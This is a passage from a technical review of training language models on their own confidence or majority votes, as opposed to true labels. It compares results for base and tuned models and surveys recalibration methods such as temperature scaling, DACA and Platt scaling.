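| 20% true labels, largest actual gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels gave almost no benefit here, because the method kept the majority labels on the other 80% of the questions. Every selection rule that kept those majority labels, including the one with access to the actual gap, gave better results when the researchers trained only on the questions with true labels. So much of CARE's advantage probably comes from discarding questions. The difference was far larger on logic puzzles, where Qwen3 4B solved 26% after training on majority labels, 85% with CARE and 90% with all true labels.

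Egashira and colleagues instead tried using true labels for whole steps. Correct rewards on every tenth step were enough to repair runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required them on every second step.

The gap is calculated separately for each question, so it doesn't show whether the same error recurs on other questions. If Wilson and colleagues are right, a true label is most useful when it corrects an error shared by many questions, but neither group tested a selection rule based on this.

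The method also can't correct errors that a tuned model repeats in every sample. When all eight responses give the same wrong answer, the gap is zero, and GRPO has no correct response to reinforce, even with the true label.

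## Training on confidence from a base model or a tuned one

If preference tuning makes confidence a worse training signal, a tuned model should gain less from confidence-based training than the base model it came from. The few relevant studies mostly find that base models gain more, but much of their gain comes from learning to finish an answer in the required format, which tuned models can usually do already.

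### The same reward for both models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and its instruct version on the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They tried three certainty rewards: self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability. Self-certainty lasted longest on both models, with these results:

| Training steps | Base, MATH-500 | Base, GSM8K | Instruct, MATH-500 | Instruct, GSM8K |
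|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 75.6% | 59.1% | 80.2% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 70.1% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% | 49.6% | 74.5% |

The base model improved for about 20 steps, while the instruct model got worse from the start. After step 20 they declined at similar rates, losing about 13 points each on MATH-500, so the main difference is the base model's early gain. Even at its best, the base model was less accurate than the instruct model was before this training, so a developer who has both would do better to use the instruct model without it.

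The early gain was almost entirely a matter of format. Before training, the base model got 291 of 496 MATH-500 problems right, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format and didn't count. After 20 steps it got 289 right, with only one in the wrong format. By step 40 the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

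Zhao and colleagues saw a more extreme case with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that mostly produced gibberish in the chat format. Self-certainty training raised its GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning that they ran with its own prompt instead of the chat format, rose only from 29.7% to 31.0%. *PRISM* (2026) also reports that a self-certainty reward is better at teaching a model to follow instructions than a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. The process reward model, however, kept the trained model from becoming overconfident.

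Some tuned models also have a fault of this kind to fix. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but these are the names of the tuned versions, and the base versions have "-Base" in their names. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer after about 2,900 tokens, then kept checking it until it reached the 3,072-token limit without giving a final answer. A reward for certainty discourages this hesitation. With token entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 rose from 59.1% to 79.8% in 60 steps. On AIME 2025 competition problems, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, its score rose from 50.0% to 61.5% in 20 steps, then fell to 30.8% by step 80.

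### Mixing the weights of a base and an instruct model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between base and instruct models to the entropy of their next-token probabilities. They show, under simplified assumptions about how the model learns, that all three rewards reduce entropy. A model that starts with high entropy can therefore become more decisive, while one that starts with low entropy soon stops exploring other lines of reasoning.

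To test this, they made models that lie between a base model and its instruct version by averaging the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward.

| Share of instruct weights ($r$) | Entropy before training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.812 | Significant |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Significant |
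| 0.10 | 0.709 | Significant |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Significant |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or none |
| 1 (instruct) | 0.377 | Little or none |

A small share of instruct weights was enough to remove the benefit. At $r = 0.20$, entropy had already fallen 86% of the way from the base model's value to the instruct model's. The results fit the entropy explanation only if there is a sharp entropy threshold between 0.436 and 0.489, because the much larger fall from 0.828 to 0.489 still left a significant gain.

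Mixing the weights also changes more than entropy. A model with 20% instruct weights may already be able to format an answer, which was the main thing the base model gained from training. Its accuracy and calibration probably change too. The experiment shows that the benefit disappears with a small share of instruct weights, but it can't show which of these changes is responsible.

Zhang and colleagues describe the later decline as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence, but they use these terms for styles of reasoning. Their evidence is that words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps" become rarer during training. They never compare the models' confidence with their accuracy, so the decline is not evidence about calibration. The same words also became rarer in both Qwen2.5-3B models over the first 20 steps, when only one was improving.

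### Tuned models have less to gain from true labels too

Other tuned models have improved with the same reward. Wilson and colleagues collected results from Zhao and colleagues for six starting models, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500:

| Starting model | Before | Self-certainty reward | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 4.6% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 60.9% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
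| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 59.5% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 71.3% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (instruction tuning only) | 49.7% | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 56.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% |

Training on self-certainty raised the two tuned models' scores by about four points each, compared with 9 to 58 points for the base models. But training on true labels raised the tuned models' scores by only slightly more than four points. Self-certainty achieved 90% of the true-label gain for Llama and 98% for OLMo, within the base models' range of 76% to 111%. The small gains therefore don't show that the tuned models' confidence was a poor signal.

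Majority rewards show a similar pattern. In a study by Shafayat and colleagues that Wilson and colleagues include, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from about 53% to 58.5% on MATH-500 with these rewards, and reached 59% with true labels.

This conflicts with the immediate decline of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The training data and the penalty for moving away from the original model were the same, so the most likely cause is the model itself. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 75% on the same two tests before training, compared with 56% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and may have had almost no room to improve. Training the Qwen model with true labels would settle this. If it also failed to improve with correct rewards, we could not infer anything about its confidence from the decline.

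### Which models last longest

He and colleagues compared how long different starting models could train before failing. They trained 11 Qwen and Llama models with majority rewards on the full DAPO-17k set. In the Qwen family, a model was failing when its majority reward reached 1, meaning all its responses to a question agreed.

| Version | Qwen, about 1.5B parameters | Llama, 8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
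| Base | Reward reached 1 by step 180 | Collapsed first, at step 40 |
| Base with extra mathematics training | Stable | Collapsed second |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Stable | Collapsed third |
| Instruct | Reward reached 1 by step 180 | Collapsed last |

In both model families, tuned models lasted at least about as long as base models before collapsing. He et al. take this as evidence against the entropy explanation, since the base models started with higher entropy than the tuned ones but collapsed sooner. They conclude that entropy is a consequence of the training dynamics and can't be used to predict how well a model will do.

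Separating how much a model improves from how long it trains before collapsing resolves part of this disagreement. A base model can improve quickly by learning the format and still collapse early, while an instruct model can gain nothing and take a long time to collapse. The Llama results are harder to explain by entropy, because the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose at first, while the base model had failed by step 40 despite its higher entropy.

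The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of preference tuning. The stable fine-tuned Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, learned by supervised training on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and had no preference tuning. The Llama model in the same row is the instruction-tuned checkpoint of Tülu 3. Neither is an earlier stage of the instruct model in the row below, so the difference between the last two rows doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning. The results also differ by family, with the instruct model doing worse than the fine-tuned one in the Qwen family and better in the Llama family. The Qwen base model with extra mathematics training was also stable, which suggests that skill at the task matters more than the type of tuning.

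He and colleagues also found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority rewards gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. They recommend a short run with majority rewards as a low-compute test of a starting model. They say the test needs no answer key, but their definition of collapse requires one because it depends on the share of rewards that are correct.

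Tuning clearly helped when the reward was the model's own verdict on its answer. On the Countdown number puzzles, the tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy, which was higher than the base version's final accuracy, and reached more than 80%. It learned with either of two prompts for checking its answers, while the base version learned with only one. The checks involve simple arithmetic and careful instruction-following, so this result may not extend to questions on which a tuned model is confidently wrong.

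### The direction of the first update

For each model, Wilson and colleagues also measured how closely the first update from Intuitor's reward aligns with the update from true labels. A value of 1 again means that the two updates point in the same direction.

| Model | Original reward | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.54 | 0.96 |
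| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.76 |

After the adjustment for response length, self-certainty is a worse guide on the two tuned models than on the three base models. One would expect this result if tuning had made the models' certainty depend more on style than on correctness. But both tuned models are Llamas and all three base models are Qwens, so the cause could equally be the model family, as Wilson and colleagues point out.

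The gap also depends on the adjustment. With the original reward, which Intuitor uses, a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, has the lowest figure. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, that model gained almost 22 points from Intuitor, slightly more than from true labels. They used different problems and changed the training settings for that model, so the comparison is rough, but the direction of the first update evidently predicts the final gain poorly.

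### Evidence from programming

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so majority voting is difficult to apply to them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, instead tested four certainty rewards on 6,753 competitive programming problems. All their starting models had already been tuned, including the one they call their base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. These are their results on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems:

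| Starting model | Reward from program tests | Best certainty reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% | Not tested |

On the first two models, certainty rewards did about as well as random ones. (The random result for the 7B model comes from a test with a longer response limit, which hardly changed the other scores.) On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty beat the reward from real tests by seven points, and it still led when the run ended at step 105. But on a newer set of problems, the two rewards scored about the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%.

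Jin and colleagues suggest that certainty rewards work once a model is large enough. However, the 7B model did badly, and He and colleagues found that smaller models usually lasted longer than larger ones. Alternatively, Qwen3-4B may have benefited from learning to stop hesitating, as it seems to have done in mathematics.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed stable in He and colleagues' majority-reward run. But with self-certainty on programming problems, its accuracy peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200, while its responses shrank from about 7,350 tokens to fewer than 650. The two studies differed in reward, subject and number of samples, and it's unclear which difference mattered most. Still, the drop shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't keep a model stable under every confidence-based reward.

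The damage was also harder to undo after longer training on self-certainty. When Jin and colleagues switched to real tests after 50 steps of self-certainty, the model reached 15.1% within another 40 steps, about the same as a model trained on real tests from the start. When they switched after 105 steps, it reached only 12.0%.

Jin and colleagues then checked whether certainty still separated right programs from wrong ones. After 105 steps, it did so less well in the models trained on certainty than in the model trained on real tests. They say this happened because training raised certainty equally for right and wrong programs. An equal rise can't fully explain the result, because their measure depends only on the order of the scores, which an equal rise leaves unchanged. Some wrong programs must rank higher relative to right ones than they do in the model trained on real tests. The paper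 doesn't give the figure for the original model, so certainty training may have damaged the ranking, or training on real tests may have improved it.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where certainty separated right from wrong answers better after Intuitor than after training on true labels. They used a base model, and their run was about half as long and ended before any collapse. Either difference could explain the contrast. They also trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems for 50 steps, which raised its programming score as much as training on mathematics had. There is no matching run from the instruct version.

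### An experiment on calibration itself

No published experiment appears to have varied a model's calibration while holding its accuracy and entropy fixed. He et al. suggest that Qwen3 models are more stable than Qwen2.5 models because their uncertainty is better calibrated, but they didn't measure calibration.

Entropy can't measure calibration because it doesn't depend on which answers are right. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Both models give their top answer a probability of 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half, so they have the same entropy. Each model's top answer is right on 75 questions, but one model is well calibrated and the other is right more often when it is less confident.

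| Model | Favourite right at 0.9 | Favourite right at 0.6 | Sampled answers right | Right if it always gives its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 60% | 67% | 75% |
| Miscalibrated | 60% | 90% | 58% | 75% |

If training only made each model always give its most probable answer, the calibrated model would gain 8 points and the miscalibrated one 17, so a larger gain is not evidence of better calibration. But if a filter with a confidence threshold of 0.8 were applied to both models' answers, 90% of the answers it kept from the calibrated model would be right, compared with only 60% from the miscalibrated one.

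Tülu 3's published checkpoints would allow a better test of preference tuning than any of the comparisons so far. A researcher could run the same confidence-based training from the checkpoints before and after DPO, having first measured each one's calibration and how well its confidence ranks answers to the same question. Training each checkpoint on true labels as well would show how much it could gain. Because DPO also lowers entropy and may change accuracy, the test would isolate the effect of the DPO stage but not the effect of calibration.

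## Recalibrating confidence, and how it holds under distribution shift

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores until they match its accuracy on questions with known answers. It takes far less compute than training and can be as simple as dividing by one number, yet few of the methods described so far use it. The main difficulty is that the right adjustment for one set of questions may be wrong for another. A model in training also keeps changing after its developer has made the adjustment.

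### One temperature for every answer

A language model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which later papers credit to Guo and colleagues, divides every logit $z_i$ by the same number $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability out, and one below 1 concentrates it. To choose $T$, a developer takes questions with known answers and finds the value that gives the right answers the highest average log-probability. This example has two questions with four options each:

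| | Logits | Top probability, $T = 1$ | Top probability, $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 5, 2.5, −5, −5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Question 2 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

The model's most probable option stays the same on both questions, so its accuracy can't change. But the model was more confident about question 2 before scaling and is more confident about question 1 afterwards. This happens because question 2 has three equally likely alternatives that all gain probability, while question 1 has only one likely alternative. With more than two options, temperature scaling can therefore slightly raise or lower AUROC. With two options, as in P(True), the top probability depends only on the gap between the logits, so scaling keeps the questions in the same order of confidence.

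Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a helpful and harmless assistant trained with RLHF. Its probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. They called it a quick experiment and showed calibration curves rather than numerical calibration errors.

If tuning raised all the base model's probabilities to the same power and rescaled them to add up to 1, a single temperature can exactly reverse its effect. For example, a temperature of 2.5 reverses a power of 2.5. But if the reward also favoured some options for their style or position, no single temperature can undo that. Kadavath and colleagues similarly warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature can't repair.

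### What rescaling can repair

Temperature scaling can completely fix a confidence filter and still do little to improve confidence weights. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, tuning raised the scores of two equal groups from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.99 and 0.85. If these scores come from a two-option question such as P(True), the best-fitting temperature is about 2.7, which changes them to 0.84 and 0.65. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 then works again, because it keeps only the first group. But if the developer weights each answer by its confidence, the wrong answers' share of the weight falls only from 28.5% to 27.5%, compared with 24% if the weights were the true accuracies.

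The temperature can't match both groups because no temperature brings a score above 0.5 down to 0.5. A second number, which shifts all the scores in the same direction, solves this. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a correction of this form, known as Platt scaling, for their judge:

$$r = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

Here $\text{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $a = 0.77$ and $b = -1.33$, the two scores in the example return to 0.9 and 0.5.

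In the version of the example where confidence in 125 wrong answers rose to 0.9, recalibration can't improve the selection. But it would lower confidence in the whole group to 0.72, so the developer would know how many errors to expect.

Recalibration can't correct a majority vote, because the same answer still has the most votes, although a lower vote share may persuade the developer to discard it. Recalibrating a certainty reward also helps little in ordinary GRPO, because GRPO's normalisation removes most changes of scale. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division by the standard deviation, so the calibrated size of each reward affected their updates.

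### Borrowing calibration from the base model

The usual way to choose a temperature requires labelled questions, which a developer who trains on pseudo-labels may not have. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model in place of labels. Its method, DACA, runs the base and tuned models on the same unlabelled questions. It then picks the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions where both models choose the same answer.

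DACA leaves out questions on which the tuned and base models disagree, because enough of them would make the tuned model far too unsure, even though tuning usually improves accuracy. Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model gives A a probability of 0.9 while the base model gives it 0.3. No temperature can bring A below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives both options a probability of 0.5 even though A may well be right.

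Luo and colleagues state that, for any number of options, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an even share of the probability. This isn't always true with more than two options, because a finite temperature fits better if the base model's favourite is a close second choice for the tuned model. Disagreements between the two models can still push the temperature too high, as Luo and colleagues saw in their own tests.

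| ECE, averaged over 57 MMLU subjects | Tuned model | DACA | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as calibrating with labels here, partly because each subject had few labelled examples. The reference model doesn't have to be the tuned model's own base. With the Gemma 3 12B base model as the reference, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.212 to 0.070.

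DACA's results also test Kadavath and colleagues' warning. On MedMCQA, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.149 after instruction tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. Using one temperature for each version reduced these figures to 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060. A temperature could therefore remove most of the calibration error that DPO added on MedMCQA.

The method assumes that the base model's confidence is right for the questions on which the two models agree, but agreement is evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a calibrated base model has 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. If the tuned model agrees with 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, the shared answers are right 86% of the time. Matching the base model's 70% would leave the tuned model underconfident on those answers.

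Luo and colleagues report that answers above the confidence threshold were more accurate with DACA, at every threshold they tried. This doesn't show that DACA improved the ranking of answers by confidence, because lowering the scores lets fewer answers pass, and a higher threshold on the original scores would also have kept fewer, more accurate answers.

A successor, Dual-Align, also uses the cases where the pre-trained and post-trained models disagree. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' predictions layer by layer. When the final answers differed, the predictions stayed close through the early layers and split sharply at a middle one. From that layer onwards, Dual-Align compares how evenly the support for each model's answer is spread over the layers, and gives this comparison more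 weight where the split is sharper.

On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.108 before correction, 0.078 with DACA, 0.029 with Dual-Align and 0.015 with a temperature fitted on labels. Dual-Align still produces only one temperature, so it has the same limits as any other method of choosing one.

### Finer corrections and further training

A single temperature adjusts every prediction in the same way, although tuning may have inflated the model's confidence in some more than others. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a layer that uses the model's internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token. They trained the layer on general instructions with responses by GPT-4. When the model's most probable token matched the response, training raised that token's probability as usual; otherwise, it pushed the probabilities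 towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The last column is calculated from the model's overall accuracy. It shows the Brier score a forecaster would get by giving every answer a confidence equal to that accuracy.

| Test | ECE, no correction | ECE, one temperature | ECE, per token | Brier, per token | Brier, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
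| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.264 | 0.218 |

The per-token correction more than halved ECE on all three tests, none of which resembled its training data. But its Brier score was only slightly better than giving every answer the same confidence on two tests, and worse on TruthfulQA, so the corrected scores would still make poor training weights. For the 13-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, a single temperature gave almost the same ECE and a better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200), so adjusting every token separately may have made confidence worse at ranking answers there.

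Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead changed the models' weights by fine-tuning four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, training only on the answer letter. They then tested the models on similar questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training.

| ECE: before, with one temperature, after fine-tuning | Similar questions | ARC-Challenge |
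|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 |

Accuracy on similar questions also rose, by one to four percentage points. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a threshold $a^*$, the highest accuracy that a given kind of model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold can become calibrated without losing accuracy, but one above it can't be perfectly calibrated, so reducing its calibration error may lower its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues believe preference-tuned models usually start below the threshold.

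They then trained the models on the text of the questions as well. Llama's accuracy on similar questions rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. On ARC-Challenge this version was no more accurate than the one trained only on answer letters, so most of the gain was specific to the training datasets.

How to find $a^*$ for a real model is still an open question. The trade-off applies only to training the weights, because a developer can still reach an ECE of zero afterwards by giving every answer the same confidence, as in the earlier example, although this loses the ranking.

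*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) reports much worse results with the same fine-tuning method, although it shares four authors with the earlier paper. On questions similar to the training set, ECE was about 0.24 for all four models, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 in the earlier paper. Llama's accuracy was higher, at 72% instead of 64%, so the new training may have pushed the models past the point where accuracy and calibration conflict. A developer can't assume that 3,000 labels will restore calibration without measuring the result.

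### A second opinion from another model family

All these repairs work with confidence from the tuned model or a reference base model. A capable model from another family may not share the tuned model's mistakes, so its opinion of a response can add information. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, used this as a training reward. A separate verifier model reads each response, and the reward for a token is the log-probability that the verifier gives it:

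$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{verifier}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They trained small models on open-ended instructions and had two language models judge the results on 805 prompts. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model, beat its starting version in 71% of comparisons, compared with 58% when RENT's token-entropy reward replaced the verifier. Two tuned models gained far less. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct won 53.3% of comparisons with its starting version and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct won 52.5%, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. With RENT, the figures were 50.5% and 51.7%.

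The trained model won 63% of comparisons when Qwen2.5-0.5B served as its own verifier, and 70% with a Gemma 4 verifier. The Gemma model was much larger, so its size may explain part of the gap, though a larger Qwen verifier brought no further improvement. Even with a verifier that had random weights, the trained model won 56%.

This reward measures how predictable a response is to another model, not whether the response is right. *Beyond Leaderboards (2026)* points out that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, because they share training data, but disagreement is a strong reason to check it.

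A second model, used as a verifier, can also help with filtering. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that how improbable an answer was under the verifier identified mistakes better than the first model's own uncertainty did, on MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K. The method needs no labels and only one pass through the verifier. A verifier of similar ability worked well on MMLU, while a stronger one helped on TriviaQA. Unlike temperature scaling, this signal could separate right answers from wrong ones when the tuned model gives them equal confidence.

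### New tasks and domains

Calibration on unfamiliar data, which Ovadia and colleagues studied in 2019, remains a problem for both image classifiers and language models. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier had an expected calibration error of 0.015 on the kind of images used to calibrate it and 0.162 on another set of digits. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, improved calibration on new question sets, but calibration there remained difficult.

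Jin, Wang and colleagues measured how well a temperature fitted on one kind of text works on another. They fitted it on either multiple-choice questions like those in the test or Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. They also tested their own method, CALM, after training on Alpaca.

| ECE on multiple-choice questions | Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | Vicuna 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
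| No correction | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature from similar questions | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Temperature from Alpaca | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| CALM, trained on Alpaca | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

The temperature from Alpaca left two of the four models worse calibrated than no correction did. But in Xiao and colleagues' tests, a temperature fitted on three sets of multiple-choice questions improved every model's calibration on a fourth set. Changing the subject within one format seems to do less harm than switching from general text to exam questions.

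CALM trains the weights and the correction together, using a problem with two levels, known as bilevel optimisation. The correction $\alpha$ contains a separate temperature and shift for each token in the vocabulary. For any given correction, the lower level finds the weights $\theta(\alpha)$ that best predict the training text. The upper level then chooses the correction that makes the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible:

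$$\max_{\alpha}\; H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\,\theta(\alpha)}\bigr) \quad \text{where } \theta(\alpha) \text{ minimises the training loss}$$

Here $f$ is the model's probability distribution and $H$ is its entropy. The upper level uses no answer labels, but entropy can't show whether confidence has fallen far enough or too far. Jin, Wang and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest ECE, which requires labels. CALM also reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. With training on similar questions, CALM did worse than simple temperature scaling on all four models.

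They also tested vote share on free-text answers, training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA. Vote share was already fairly well calibrated on these questions before training, with an average ECE of 0.085, and CALM lowered it to 0.067.

Distribution shift can make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on picking out names in financial text. Vote share had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for token probabilities. But on both unfamiliar kinds of text, accuracy dropped in the group with the highest vote share, which a filter would keep, because the model repeated the same mistakes across samples. The AUROC of token probabilities also fell, from 0.80 to about 0.70.

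In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. They were also poorly calibrated on LAMBADA, with a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.85.

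In that case the predictions were far too low. The version trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on grade-school mathematics, which was in neither training set, while the version trained on four tasks was overconfident, so a developer can't guess which way to adjust confidence on a new task. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding calibrated confidence during training works better than adding such a predictor afterwards, on both familiar and new tasks.

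How well corrections without labels work also depends on the data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a model using agreement between its samples. When the test languages differed from those in the calibration data, this method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data, but it was worse than no correction when transferred between mathematics datasets.

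The most extreme failure comes from models that answer questions about video. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activations whether it had seen enough to answer. The probe's ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on another benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with its old threshold and 87% with one chosen for the new data. These figures add up to about 100%, so the new threshold may have just made the probe give the more common answer nearly every time. Temperature scaling couldn't have corrected the errors made with the old threshold, because in a yes-or-no decision it leaves every probability on the same side of a 50% cut-off.

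### When the model itself changes

Training on confidence creates a second kind of shift, even if the questions stay the same, because it changes the model's answers and its confidence in them. A certainty reward makes this worse by raising confidence directly, so a temperature chosen at the start of training gradually becomes too low.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how well recalibration held during training for a separate judge. They fitted their two-number correction on other models' answers and left it unchanged for 100 training steps. The gap between the judge's rewards and the truth stayed stable over the 25,600 answers that Qwen wrote during training. This case is easier than one where a model supplies its own confidence, because the judge's weights didn't change. The correction failed on the hardest problems, so a change in difficulty mattered more than 100 steps of training.

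*Temperature, Not Knowledge* provides the closest evidence for a model trained on its own outputs. Refitting the temperature after five rounds removed about two thirds of the calibration error in one version of the training.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a predictor that goes out of date, though in a different setting. They trained a model to propose changes to other language models' training. Testing each of 25,600 proposals in a real experiment could take more than a million GPU-hours, so a second, frozen model predicted how much each proposal would help, and this prediction served as the reward. When the predictor used a fixed set of past results, its ranking of proposals eventually became worse than random.

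To prevent this, Lin and colleagues periodically ran real experiments on the current model's highest-rated proposals and gave the predictor the results, which largely preserved its ranking. The same approach would suit a confidence filter, since training reinforces the highest-scoring answers, and errors among them do the most harm. But a developer who labels only those answers learns nothing about the accuracy of lower scores, which confidence weighting also uses.

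A single correction may also not be enough when a shift affects some data more than the rest. Alam and colleagues built a malware detector that undergoes both kinds of shift every month, as new software appears and the detector retrains on its own labels. Its confidence fell further on malware than on harmless programs, so they gave each class its own threshold and kept adjusting both.

No published study appears to have measured how often a model's own confidence needs recalibrating during training, or how many labels this would take. A rough calculation suggests that the number of labels could be modest. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that their correction reached its best quality with about 100 labels. If a developer checks 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 90% of such answers are right, the standard error is three percentage points, so a fall to 80% would usually be visible. Repeating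 the check every 100 steps of a 1,000-step run would take 1,000 labels, or about 6% of the problems in DAPO-17k. But majority-reward runs with bad settings collapsed within 20 steps, so these checks would sometimes come too late.

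## Proper scoring rules as training rewards

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence after training. A developer with an answer key can instead reward accurate confidence during training. The model writes an answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the reward depends on both. The formula matters because several natural choices reward exaggerated confidence.

### Rewards that encourage exaggeration

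Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence $q$. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The crudest reward is $q$ itself, which the model maximizes by stating 100% confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

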